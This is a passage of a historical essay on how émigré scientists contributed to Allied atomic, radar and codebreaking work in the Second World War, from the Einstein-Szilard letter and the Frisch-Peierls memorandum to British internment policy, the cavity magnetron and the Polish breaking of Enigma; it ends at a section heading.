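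An American, George Pegram, made the first approach to the government. In March 1939 Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, arranged for Fermi to address the Navy, which asked only to be kept informed. Szilard later heard that a Navy adviser had telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

In July Szilard calculated that a chain reaction would probably work in natural uranium combined with graphite, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. He and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they drove to his summer cottage on Long Island to ask him to warn Belgium. He had not heard of the chain reaction but understood at once. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, advised Szilard to go to the president instead. Szilard drafted a short letter and a long one, and Einstein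 signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939.

In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein (1939) suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted to serve, perhaps unofficially, as a contact with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed, look into the supply of uranium ore and help the university laboratories by raising money from private donors and borrowing equipment from industry. Einstein did not ask for a programme to build a bomb, which he thought conceivable but "much less certain" than a source of power. He imagined a bomb that a boat could carry into a port but that might be too heavy for an aircraft.

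### The first $6,000

Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, according to the US Department of Energy. Eight days later, Roosevelt told Einstein that he had convened a board to investigate (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*). Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the board, called the Uranium Committee, and the Army and Navy each supplied a member.

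Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended the first meeting on 21 October. They wanted the government's approval so that they could approach private foundations. Money came up almost by accident, when Teller passed on a colleague's opinion about how much the research could use. Szilard said that graphite would cost about $2,000 and that further experiments might bring the total to $6,000. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, objected that morale, not weapons, won wars. Wigner replied that in that case someone should reexamine the Army's budget. Adamson then told them they could have the money.

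It arrived in February 1940. Szilard recalled that between June 1939 and the following spring nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. Officials were not solely to blame, since Fermi had turned to cosmic rays while he waited for the graphite. Szilard ended the delay by sending a paper on the graphite system to a journal and having Einstein warn the government that the paper would be published unless somebody took an interest.

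The émigrés' citizenship then became an obstacle. Szilard, Fermi and Wigner joined a group of technical advisers, but by Szilard's account Briggs opened its meeting by announcing that he would dissolve it. The sums under discussion were around half a million dollars, and if the work failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of men who were not "American citizens of long standing". Szilard blamed this decision for a six-month standstill. Smyth does not mention this reason, and describes what was probably the same meeting, on 15 June 1940, as ending in a recommendation to spend about $140,000. The government had not acted on the recommendation when it reorganised military research that month. The two accounts are compatible. The new Uranium Committee had no émigré members, although one of its physicists often consulted Wigner and Teller.

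Columbia received $40,000 starting in November 1940. A year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

The émigrés had also made a weak case for a weapon, because their work on slow neutrons in natural uranium pointed towards a power source. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed the subject. Its *Report of the Uranium Committee* recommended a more intensive effort over the next six months, chiefly on the slow chain reaction, and predicted no atomic bombs before 1945. To address any concern about wasting physicists, it said that most of those at Columbia and Chicago were not qualified for important posts in other defence projects.

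### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

By then, a better argument had existed in Britain for more than a year. Frisch had come to Birmingham in the summer of 1939 at the invitation of Mark Oliphant, the Australian head of the physics department, who had recruited Rudolf Peierls two years earlier. Frisch and Peierls had time to think about uranium because officials regarded them as enemy aliens and kept them off the department's secret radar work.

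Most physicists who had considered a uranium bomb had assumed it would need tons of the metal. In the autumn of 1939 Peierls published a formula for the critical mass of a pure material in which fast neutrons cause the fissions. He put no numbers into it because nobody had good measurements. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) presents his work as an attempt to correct the French physicist Francis Perrin's calculation for ordinary uranium. Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235, the isotope that Bohr had identified as the one slow neutrons split. They estimated the missing quantities, applied the formula and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

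No one would have tried to separate tons of uranium-235 from natural uranium, but the result reduced the estimated amount needed to about a kilogram, which seemed possible. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) conceded that the known separation methods were slow and that nobody had yet applied them to uranium. Frisch and Peierls had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost but thought it "certainly not prohibitive". They expected an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite that would probably destroy the centre of a big city.

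Frisch and Peierls also warned that the explosion would leave radioactive material that could kill people who entered the area days afterwards, and that the wind might carry a lethal dose several miles. They proposed teams with measuring instruments and lead-covered vehicles to mark out the danger zone. They wrote that the bomb could probably not be used without killing large numbers of civilians, and that this "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

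Still, they wanted Britain to start work immediately. All the relevant theory was in print, so Germany might already be building the weapon. No shelter would protect a population on a large scale, and the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Separation would take months even if all went well, so Britain would be too late if it waited for proof of a German bomb. If nobody in Germany had thought of the bomb, a rumour might be enough to suggest it, so they asked the government to keep the paper secret.

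The moral passage is worded more weakly than Lee (2022) suggests in *Crucial?*, which reads it as essentially ruling out any use of the bomb. Frisch and Peierls qualified their point with "may", then considered an attack near a naval base before observing that this too would probably kill many civilians. They recommended having the weapon as a deterrent and left the decision about using it to others.

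### Why a bad estimate led to a sound decision

Reed gives the modern value of the critical mass as about 46 kilograms, some 77 times the 1940 figure. He attributes the error to Frisch and Peierls overestimating how readily a fast neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the value they chose for this likelihood, though far too high, was not unreasonable given what physicists knew at the time.

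The critical radius is proportional to the distance neutrons typically travel in the metal, and the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. A moderate error in the radius therefore produces a much larger error in the mass. Since 4.25³ is about 77, an error of little more than a factor of four in the radius accounts for the whole discrepancy.

Other physicists soon suspected that the figure was too low. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) follows the estimates through the next three years.

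| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee, Britain | 9 kg ("most likely") to 43 kg ("pessimistic") |
| November 1941 | Compton's committee, United States | 2 to 100 kg |
| March 1943 | Los Alamos laboratory, United States | about 60 kg |

A government deciding on a bomb project in 1940 or 1941 needed to know whether an aircraft could carry the bomb and whether a factory could separate enough uranium-235 during the war. The answers were the same whether a bomb needed 600 grams or 46 kilograms. A factory producing one kilogram a day, the rate British planners later proposed, would take about 14 hours to make the smaller amount and about six and a half weeks to make the larger. If a bomb had needed several tons, the same factory would have taken years to make enough for one.

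Frisch and Peierls also identified the critical size as the only real uncertainty in their argument. They warned that a larger value would increase the technical difficulties, and recommended separating a small sample to settle the question. But their optimism distorted the rest of the paper. They thought a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention, whereas the plants eventually built were among the largest factories in the world. Fortunately for Britain, its own experts raised the estimate of the critical size at least fifteenfold before anyone asked for a factory.

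### The MAUD Committee

The two refugees could not take the paper to ministers themselves, so Oliphant sent it to Henry Tizard of Imperial College, who chaired the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard doubted that uranium would lead to anything of military importance, but he asked G. P. Thomson to look into it. Thomson's own experiments with natural uranium had failed by February 1940, and he was ready to give up the subject.

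Thomson's group became known as the MAUD Committee. Its members included John Cockcroft, Oliphant and James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, although the committee was investigating their idea. Thomson arranged for them to serve as consultants.

The committee worked for over a year and reported in July 1941. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". They concluded that a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. They proposed a plant that would separate the isotopes as a gas and produce about a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month. The plant would cost roughly £5 million and need workers as skilled as those who made turbines. Imperial Chemical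 Industries, which had consulted an engineer at the electrical manufacturer Metropolitan-Vickers, thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

These estimates added a judgement from industry about a factory, which Frisch and Peierls had been unable to provide. The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money. It was also running short of scientists. The estimates of cost and date proved far too optimistic, but officials could now compare the project with other uses of steel and skilled workers.

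Encouraged by his scientific adviser, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann (by then Lord Cherwell), Winston Churchill agreed in the late summer to an atomic weapons programme, which took the code name Tube Alloys. He remarked that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but should not stand in the way of improvement. Lee describes him as the first national leader to approve such a programme.

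### Oliphant in America

The Americans already had information from Britain. Cockcroft had shared early British findings during the Tizard Mission, a scientific exchange in the autumn of 1940. In July 1941 a draft of the MAUD report reached Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research, and his deputy James Conant, a chemist. The official history on Atomic Archive treats the report as the turning point because it set out a specific plan from scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt trusted. But many of the physicists whose support the programme would need still did not know the report's contents.

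Oliphant flew over in August, officially to discuss radar. He found that Briggs had a "mild mania about this secrecy business". He attended a meeting of the Uranium Committee and described the British results himself. In late September he went to Berkeley to see Ernest Lawrence, an American Nobel laureate who built particle accelerators. He showed Lawrence the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and, through him, met Robert Oppenheimer. Oliphant had no authority to share this information and told them so. Szilard later joked that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant.

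That September Lawrence, Compton and Conant met in Chicago and agreed that the programme should move faster. On 9 October Bush presented the British view to Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt agreed to a larger programme with its own funding and a full exchange of information with Britain. He also wrote to Churchill suggesting a coordinated or even joint effort. Churchill took two months to reply and then did not commit himself, which Lee considers one of his more serious errors in dealing with the United States.

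Meanwhile, Compton's committee had turned directly to the question of a bomb, and on 6 November it reported that an all-out effort might produce bombs in significant numbers within three or four years (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). It estimated that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and that other costs would be around $30 million. The British had estimated about $20 million for the plant, at the wartime exchange rate. The committee did not consider the exact critical mass of major importance, because a larger bomb would also do more damage. On 6 December, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Conant told the Uranium Committee that the government would make an "all out" effort.

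### How much time the émigrés saved

The British and American reviews were only partly independent. Smyth called them independent because Compton's committee never received the British report. But Compton's report discusses a British calculation of the bomb's destructive effect, and Bush and Conant knew that the British were optimistic when they asked for the review. To the extent that the reviews were independent, the Americans might have reached the same conclusion without Frisch and Peierls. Compton and Lawrence had asked for the new review partly because of recent American measurements on uranium-235 and growing confidence that isotope separation would work.

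The MAUD Committee warned that its approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist", including a German one, which is some evidence against giving the émigrés too much credit. But Szilard, Fermi, Wigner and Teller were more than capable and had the same published theory, and they spent 1940 trying to make a slow chain reaction work in natural uranium. Frisch's question was simple once asked, but the American programme gave it little attention for over a year.

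Roosevelt's decision of October 1941 came about eighteen months after the memorandum. If the Americans would have reached that point at about the same time without help, the memorandum gained Britain up to eighteen months and the United States almost nothing. If they needed the British report to change direction, the memorandum also saved them an unknown number of months. The second possibility fits the official history better. The letter to Roosevelt is less likely to have gained that much time, since it led to a committee and $6,000, and the work then nearly stopped.

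In both countries the émigrés depended on people with better standing. Pegram, Oliphant, Thomson and Lawrence had access to officials whom Szilard or Peierls could not reach, and Bush and Cherwell could speak directly to heads of government. No émigré attended Bush's briefing of Roosevelt on 9 October.

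## Radar and the treatment of enemy aliens, 1939–1945

The United States spent nearly $3 billion on radar during the war, about one and a half times what it spent on atomic bombs, according to Time's *Science* (1945). Émigrés had little to do with the main inventions in Allied radar, though they often appear in accounts of it. Britain had kept radar secret for years before the war, while nuclear physics was still being published in open journals, so security rules excluded refugees from radar but not from uranium research. Radar also depended on electronics engineers, and British and American electrical companies already employed plenty of them.

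### Tribunals and secret work

Around 80,000 potential enemy aliens were living in Britain when war broke out, according to the BBC's *Fact File*. Between September and December 1939 the Home Office ran 120 tribunals to sort them by risk. The tribunals put fewer than 600 people in category A, for immediate internment, and about 6,500 doubtful cases in category B. Some 64,000 went into category C as no security risk, and more than 55,000 of these were officially recognised as refugees from Nazi oppression. Aberystwyth University's *Internment* notes that officials forbade some aliens to use cars or bicycles, or to own cameras or maps, including those in guidebooks.

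A lawyer usually chaired each tribunal, and standards varied widely. Nationally, tribunals put about 9 per cent of cases in category B. In Leeds, under a chairman named Willoughby Jardine, the figure was 80 per cent (Cohen, 2021, *Challenging the injustice of wartime internment*). The judge at Cambridge reasoned that if he were the German government, he would send spies there disguised as refugee scientists. He put many of the university's émigrés and their families in category B without any evidence against them.

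Even a category C certificate did not give its holder access to secret work. Soon after war began, the Admiralty gave Mark Oliphant's physics department at Birmingham a contract to develop transmitting tubes for ten-centimetre radar. Most of the department switched to this work, but Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls could not. Still, Peierls recalled in his memoirs that Oliphant would bring him supposedly academic problems about electromagnetic waves inside a metal cavity, and that each man knew the other understood what they were for.

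The rule applied to secret projects. Britain had no secret uranium project at the start of 1940, so Frisch and Peierls needed no permission for their calculation. Franz Simon also turned to uranium and worked on separating its isotopes at Oxford, where the Clarendon Laboratory held the matching contract for receiving tubes.

### The cavity magnetron

In 1939, British coastal radar could already detect high-flying aircraft about 150 miles away, using waves more than ten metres long. Sets in aircraft used waves of 1.5 metres, still too long for a narrow beam. Much of each pulse went straight down, and the strong echo from the ground hid the weaker echo of any aircraft whose distance exceeded the fighter's altitude. A night fighter's radar at 3,000 metres therefore could not detect aircraft beyond about three kilometres. Shortening the wavelength to ten centimetres would allow an antenna one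 fifteenth as wide to produce the same beam. Oliphant wanted a tube that could deliver pulses of about a kilowatt at that wavelength.

His group concentrated on the klystron, an American tube in which a beam of electrons passes through resonating metal chambers. John Randall, who had come from industry, and Henry Boot, a 22-year-old graduate student, were left with a minor problem in detectors and needed a source of microwaves for testing. Boot recalled that neither of them "was doing anything much" at the time (Redhead, 2001, *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*). One afternoon in November 1939, at the risk of annoying their colleagues, they settled the basic design of a tube that combined the klystron's chambers with the older magnetron.

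In a cavity magnetron, a heated rod runs through the centre of a hollow copper block and gives off electrons. A high voltage pulls them outwards while a magnetic field bends their paths, so they circle the rod. They pass a ring of slots, each opening into a cavity drilled in the copper. Like an organ pipe, each cavity has a natural frequency set by its dimensions, and the passing electrons feed energy into its oscillation. A loop of wire in one cavity draws off the power.

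The first tube ran on 21 February 1940, at about the time Frisch and Peierls were doing their calculation in the same department. It produced 400 watts continuously at 9.8 centimetres. Sealing wax held its joints together, and a pump maintained the vacuum. The General Electric Company (GEC) at Wembley, unrelated to the American firm, turned it into a sealed tube that could go into an aircraft. E. C. S. Megaw's team there drove it with short pulses at very high voltage and fitted a larger, oxide-coated rod. Engineers had thought returning electrons would destroy such a coating, until the French engineer Maurice Ponte brought a working example from Paris on 8 May 1940, two days before Germany invaded France. GEC's tubes reached 5 kilowatts by 1 July, 10 in August and as much as 100 in September.

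Others had built cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot, who almost certainly did not know this. Redhead lists a Bell Telephone Laboratories patent application of 1934, a Soviet tube of 1936–37 that produced 300 watts at ten centimetres, and a Japanese one that produced 500 watts by 1939. The Soviet tube seems not to have been used in any radar set. In 1941 the Japanese built a prototype very similar to the British production model, but they lacked the magnet material and the factories to make it in quantity. Britain's advantage therefore came as much from GEC's engineering as from the idea.

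Short waves made radar practical for night fighters, small escort ships and bombers that had to find a city through cloud. They also helped aircraft surprise German U-boats on the surface in early 1943, because the U-boats' receivers could detect radar at metre wavelengths but not at ten centimetres. Germany lost about 40 U-boats that May, though long-range aircraft, escort carriers and codebreaking also contributed.

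### Mass internment

Germany's rapid victories in the spring of 1940 raised fears of a "fifth column", residents who would secretly help an invader. In May the government cleared enemy aliens from coastal areas and interned those in category B. By June its orders covered German, Austrian and Italian men over 16, and women in the two higher risk categories. Cohen puts the number of refugees interned at about 26,700, and Aberystwyth University gives about 28,000 for all enemy aliens. Hansard (1940) records the Home Secretary's figure for October as 22,200, which included only German and Austrian civilians.

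| Category | Placed in it by the tribunals | Germans and Austrians interned by October 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| A (high risk) | under 600 | 1,700 |
| B (doubtful) | about 6,500 | 5,000 |
| C (no security risk) | about 64,000 | 13,200 |
| Not classified | – | 2,300 |

The government's own tribunals had already cleared nearly three in five of the internees. The number in category A had also roughly tripled, so officials must have reclassified people or added new arrivals.

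Britain shipped 4,400 of the 22,200 to Canada and 2,200 to Australia. On 2 July a German submarine sank the *Arandora Star* on its way to Canada. Aberystwyth University puts the death toll at over 700, and the Royal Society's *Detained in Douglas* (2018) puts it at more than 800, including crew. The Home Office wrote to the wife of the pharmacologist Heinz Schild that he had drowned, but he was in a camp on the Isle of Man. That month over 2,500 men left for Australia on the *Dunera*, where guards stole their watches and wedding rings.

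Two days after the sinking, an MP asked the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, to gather the alien scientists into a supervised colony where they could pool their knowledge for the war. Anderson thought this impracticable and told the House, according to Hansard, that he was already exempting or releasing any scientist who was well disposed to Britain and able to help the war effort.

The release of interned scientists did not go smoothly. The historian Paul Weindling describes how the Home Office set up case-by-case releases in August, with a Royal Society committee advising it on each applicant's scientific distinction and likely value to the war. The published rules did not cover category B, which left out many of the Cambridge scientists. When the government planned a tribunal to review such cases, it proposed Jardine as chairman, so he might have heard appeals against his own rulings.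 In October Esther Simpson, the secretary of the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning, was still protesting at the detention of scientists "who are most urgently needed in universities". She was forwarding a telegram from the scientist Fabius Gross and the Cambridge pharmacologist Hans Schlossmann, who both already had the Royal Society's backing.

By then the Home Office had released about 4,600 of the Germans and Austrians, roughly a fifth. By 1942, fewer than 5,000 people were still interned. The government later accepted that it had "acted precipitately", in the words of The National Archives.

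### The Tizard Mission and the MIT Radiation Laboratory

While Britain was interning refugees, it was also preparing to share its radar secrets with the United States, which was still neutral. Early in 1940 Henry Tizard had suggested giving the United States and Canada access to British military science in return for help with technology and production. Ministers and officials argued about the proposal for months, and Churchill gave final approval on 9 August. Tizard flew ahead, and the rest of the party sailed from Liverpool with a black metal box that held blueprints, films and magnetron number 12 from GEC. None of the mission's seven members, who included John Cockcroft and the radar scientist Edward Bowen, was an émigré.

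On 19 September Cockcroft and Bowen showed the magnetron to the Americans at the Washington apartment of Alfred Loomis, who chaired the American committee on microwaves. Nothing the Americans had could match its ten kilowatts. Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in his diary that his country could now start "two years ahead of where we were". When Bell Telephone Laboratories ran the tube on 6 October, it produced a glow about an inch long at the output. Bell's engineers then X-rayed it, found eight cavities where the drawings showed six, and suspected a trick. Megaw, reached by telephone, remembered that he had changed the design and forgotten to update the drawings.

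Bell agreed to make thirty copies and by 2 December had delivered five to the new Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which the government had set up to develop microwave radar. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later research centre at the university, puts the Radiation Laboratory's peak staff in 1945 at 3,500 and its spending at nearly $4 million a month. Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory* gives 3,897 staff in August 1945 and contracts worth $106.8 million in total. The laboratory developed over 100 radar systems, and industry produced $1.5 billion worth of equipment to its designs, about fourteen times the value of its contracts. MIT News credits it with almost half of the radar deployed in the war.

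Production of the tube grew even faster. GEC and a second British firm had made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941, and Oliphant's own workshop made about 1,000 between 1941 and 1943. By the end of the war, American and Canadian factories had made well over a million. If Stimson was right about the two years, they came from one government giving another a working device and its drawings. No émigré in American radar contributed nearly as much to the country.

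### What émigrés did once admitted

The United States left most German refugees at liberty, but secret work generally required citizenship or a special clearance. Hans Bethe, a theoretical physicist, had lost his post at Tübingen in 1933 and moved to Cornell University by way of Britain. Before he had clearance, he worked out a theory of how projectiles penetrate armour. The Army classified his paper on it, and Bethe, who was not yet an American citizen, could no longer see it. He received clearance in December 1941 and joined the Radiation Laboratory.

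There Bethe studied how microwaves pass through a hole much smaller than their wavelength. When two waveguides, the metal pipes that carry microwaves, share a wall with such a hole, a small and predictable fraction of the power leaks from one to the other. The electric and magnetic parts of the leaking wave reinforce each other in one direction and cancel in the other. Engineers could therefore measure a radar's outgoing power separately from the power reflected back towards the transmitter. This helped people test and adjust radar sets, but it was not essential to the war effort. Bethe left for the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943.

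Felix Bloch, a Swiss physicist who gave up a post at Leipzig in 1933 and went to Stanford, worked briefly at Los Alamos before joining the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which developed ways of jamming and deceiving enemy radar. In his best-known work from this period, done just after the war, he used radio techniques he had learned at Harvard to detect the magnetism of atomic nuclei, the basis of magnetic resonance imaging. He shared the 1952 Nobel Prize in Physics with Edward Purcell, an American who had spent the war at the Radiation Laboratory. Arthur von Hippel's measurements of insulating materials at MIT probably did more for wartime radar sets than the radar work of either Bethe or Bloch.

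In Britain, Rudolf Kompfner made the most original contribution. He was a Viennese architect who had moved to England in the 1930s and studied physics in his spare time. The authorities briefly detained him, then recruited him in 1941 for secret work on microwave tubes at Birmingham. Two years earlier, the same department had excluded Frisch and Peierls from that work.

In 1943 Kompfner invented the travelling-wave tube, which amplifies weak microwave signals. A beam of electrons runs down the middle of a coiled wire that carries the signal. The signal moves along the wire at nearly the speed of light, but because of the winding it advances down the tube only about as fast as the electrons. Its electric field speeds some electrons up and slows others down, so they gather into bunches, which give up energy to the signal. Since it has no resonating cavity, the tube can amplify a wide range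 of frequencies at once. The tube came too late to matter much to wartime radar. John Pierce, one of the Bell engineers who had met Bowen in October 1940, developed it further, and it became a standard amplifier for long-distance links and communications satellites.

Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, two Viennese students at Trinity College, Cambridge, first met in an internment camp. The government sent both to Canada and took fifteen months to declare Gold a friendly alien and bring him back, according to the biographical entry *Gold, Thomas*. Bondi said in an interview published by Humanists UK that he was also interned for fifteen months. Gold joined British astronomer Fred Hoyle's naval radar group in the summer of 1942, about a year after his release, so internment accounts for only part of the delay before he began radar work.

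The entry *Bondi, Hermann* records that Bondi worked for the Admiralty on the theory of the magnetron. By then the tube was already in mass production. John Sayers at Birmingham had achieved its largest gain in efficiency in September 1941 by connecting alternate segments of the copper block with metal straps, which in one comparison raised the efficiency from 12 to 55 per cent. Gold's work may have reached service in time, since he reportedly worked out how landing craft could use radar to find the right beaches on D-Day.

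Domb (2003) recalls in *Fred Hoyle and Naval Radar 1941–5* that the engineers who ran the Admiralty's radar establishment were scornful of theorists and did not know what to do with them. When Domb arrived in July 1941, he and Hoyle had a hut to themselves. Domb credits Hoyle with the group's most important results: estimating an aircraft's height with metre-wave radar, explaining why centimetre waves sometimes travelled abnormally, and detecting aircraft through clouds of metal strips dropped to confuse radar.

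Kompfner, Bondi and Gold are also poor examples of German or Austrian science moving abroad. Kompfner was an architect and the other two were undergraduates, so none of them had a scientific career to bring with him. Austria lost their talent, but they gained most of their expertise in Britain, which trained the two students and gave Kompfner his first laboratory.

### Security and its cost

The government had good reason to protect radar. Germany had no cavity magnetron of its own and did not discover the British one until 2 February 1943, almost three years after it first ran. A bomber carrying one crashed near Rotterdam that day, and the charge meant to destroy the set failed to explode. German engineers copied it quickly, so a spy at Birmingham in 1940 could have given them a dangerous head start. Officials could not easily check the past of an émigré whose records were in Berlin or Vienna.

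But Britain could keep radar secret by controlling who entered the laboratory, without interning a pharmacologist or a student. Keeping refugees out of radar also did little harm in 1940, because Randall, Boot and GEC developed the magnetron without them. Peierls might have improved the theory of the magnetron, but the early improvements came mostly from changes in how it was built. His exclusion from radar also happened, by luck, to leave him free to work on uranium.

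Internment was harder to justify. It took scientists away from work that was not secret and led to the deaths of some refugees. Tribunals had already cleared most of the people it harmed. It also did not reliably find spies. Britain interned the German physicist Klaus Fuchs, shipped him to Canada and released him, and he later passed secrets from the bomb project to the Soviet Union.

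## Codebreaking and the Polish mathematicians, 1932–1945

The exiles who contributed most to Allied codebreaking came from the Polish army's Cipher Bureau. Britain kept this work as secret as radar and admitted very few émigrés from Germany to it. By the time the Poles fled in September 1939, they had understood Enigma for more than six years, but they could no longer afford the equipment to read it regularly.

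### How Rejewski found the wiring

The Cipher Bureau bought a commercial Enigma in the late 1920s, but the military version had different wiring and an added plugboard. There are 26! ways to wire a rotor, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so nobody could find the right one by trial and error. The bureau realised earlier than its foreign counterparts that it needed mathematicians, and it ran a course in Poznań for mathematics students who knew German. In September 1932 it hired three of them, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. That autumn it assigned Enigma to Rejewski, who worked on it alone.

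Rejewski began with the first six letters of each message. A German operator set his machine to a position that everyone used that day. He then chose a three-letter starting position for his own message, called the message key, and enciphered it twice in case of poor reception. The first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Rejewski's *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* gives the example of three messages that began *dmqvbn*, *vonpuy* and *pucfmg*. Their first and fourth letters link *d* to *v*, *v* to *p*, and *p* to *f*, and further messages extend the chain until it returns to *d*. About 60 messages were enough to complete all the loops for one day.

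Operators also liked lazy keys such as *aaa*. By testing such guesses against the loops, Rejewski worked out what the machine did to every letter at each of the six positions. This gave him six equations, of which the first was:

A = S H P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

A is the substitution he had found for the first letter. S is the plugboard, H the wiring between the plugboard and the rotors, and N the right-hand rotor. Q stands for the other two rotors and the reflector, which sent the current back through the machine. P moves each letter one place along the alphabet, to allow for the rotor turning one step, and ⁻¹ marks the reverse of a substitution. The other five equations differed only in how far N had turned.

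This still left too many unknowns. In December 1932 Rejewski's superiors gave him papers that Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, had obtained from a spy in the German cipher service. They included the daily settings for September and October, which gave him S. He assumed that H followed the order of the keyboard, as in the commercial machine, and made no progress until he guessed that it followed alphabetical order. He then found the wiring of the right-hand rotor at the first attempt. The Germans had changed the order of the rotors between the two months, so he could solve a second rotor in the same way, and the remaining wiring was then easy to work out.

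Rejewski considered the French papers decisive. He later found another approach, but it was laborious, and he doubted that his director would have had the patience to fund it. So the Poles needed a richer ally's spy even for the part of the work that seems purely mathematical.

### Bombas and perforated sheets

Once the Poles knew the wiring, they could copy the machine. After a prototype in early 1933, they had 70 copies built in Poland and four in France, according to Crypto Museum's *Polish Enigma double*. But they still had to find the settings, which the Germans were changing every day by the end of 1936.

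The plugboard changed the letters in Rejewski's loops but not the lengths of the loops, so he designed the cyclometer to measure the lengths at every rotor position. The three rotors could be arranged in six orders, each with 17,576 positions, making 105,456 in total. The catalogue of loop lengths took over a year to make and reduced the search for a day's settings to between 10 and 20 minutes. In November 1937 the Germans replaced the reflector, and the Poles had to start the catalogue again. Even so, during a two-week count in early 1938 they read 75 per cent of the Enigma messages they intercepted. Rejewski thought a few more staff could have raised this to 90 per cent.

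On 15 September 1938 the Germans told each operator to choose his own position for enciphering the message key, so the messages no longer shared a set of loops. Within weeks the Poles had two new methods. Both relied on messages whose enciphered key happened to have the same letter in, say, first and fourth place.

Rejewski's machine, the *bomba*, needed three messages that repeated the same letter. Its motor drove six sets of Enigma rotors through all 17,576 positions in about two hours, and the machine showed where all three repeats could have occurred. Each bomba tested one of the six possible rotor orders, so the Poles built six. The method failed if the plugboard had altered the repeated letter.

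Zygalski's perforated sheets did not have this weakness. A repeat was possible at only about 40 per cent of rotor positions. For each position of the left-hand rotor, the Poles drew a grid of the positions of the other two and cut holes wherever a repeat could occur. They then stacked one sheet for each message with a repeat, shifted the sheets to match the messages' starting positions, and looked for a hole that went through the whole stack. Each message ruled out about 60 per cent of the remaining positions. Ten messages would reduce the 17,576 positions for each rotor order to roughly two (17,576 × 0.4¹⁰), and a few more would usually identify the correct order and position.

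### From six rotor orders to sixty

On 15 December 1938 the Germans issued two more rotors. The machine still held three at a time, but operators now chose them from five. The number of possible rotor orders rose from 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60.

The Poles soon worked out the wiring of the new rotors too, using messages from the SD, the Nazi party's security service, which had started using the rotors but still enciphered its message keys in the old way. The Poles now understood the whole machine but had far too little equipment, as the table shows.

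| | Needed for 6 orders | Needed for 60 orders | What the Poles had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombas | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Sets of 26 perforated sheets | 6 | 60 | 2 |
| Holes to cut, at about 1,000 a sheet | 156,000 | 1,560,000 | 52,000 |

The Polish historian Władysław Kozaczuk wrote that 60 bombas would have cost fifteen times the bureau's annual equipment budget. The bureau already had six, and at that price the other 54 would have taken thirteen and a half years' budget. The sheets mainly took labour. The Poles cut the holes with razor blades alongside their normal work and finished two sets in roughly eleven weeks. At that pace, the other 58 would have taken about six years.

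More money for bombas would not have been enough, however. On 1 January 1939 the Germans raised the number of letter pairs swapped on the plugboard to between seven and ten. Ten pairs left only six of the 26 letters unchanged, so even 60 bombas would often have failed. The sheets are a better example of knowledge limited by a lack of resources, because they worked whatever the plugboard settings were.

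Rejewski recalled that the bureau could now read military messages about one time in ten. Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, puts the figure at one in thirty, because the finished sheets covered only two rotor orders. Gordon Welchman was a Cambridge mathematician who built up the section for German army and air force Enigma at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. In July 1939 the SD also adopted the new procedure, and the Poles could no longer read its messages either.

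### The handover

Polish, French and British codebreakers met in Paris in January 1939. According to the history website Poland in Exile, the Poles had orders to reveal their solution only if the others had made progress, and the others had not. By July war was close. *Poland gives Brits key to breaking WW2 Enigma 78 yrs ago TODAY* (2017), an article from the Polish news agency PAP, gives the shortage of money as another reason for sharing the secret.

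On 25 July, at Pyry near Warsaw, the Poles showed their guests everything they had and gave each ally a copy of the machine. Dilly Knox, the chief British expert on Enigma, first asked about H, the wiring that had delayed Rejewski, and was furious to learn how simple the answer was.

Bletchley Park began making perforated sheets, probably in August 1939, and had a complete set for all 60 rotor orders by about January 1940. The work took about five months and would have taken the Poles years. Both countries had the same method and the same knowledge of the machine, but Britain could spare more people to punch the sheets. Welchman believes that the mathematician Alan Turing took a set to the Poles, who were by then working near Paris, on 17 January. The Poles found their first wartime settings that day.

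### What Britain and the United States supplied

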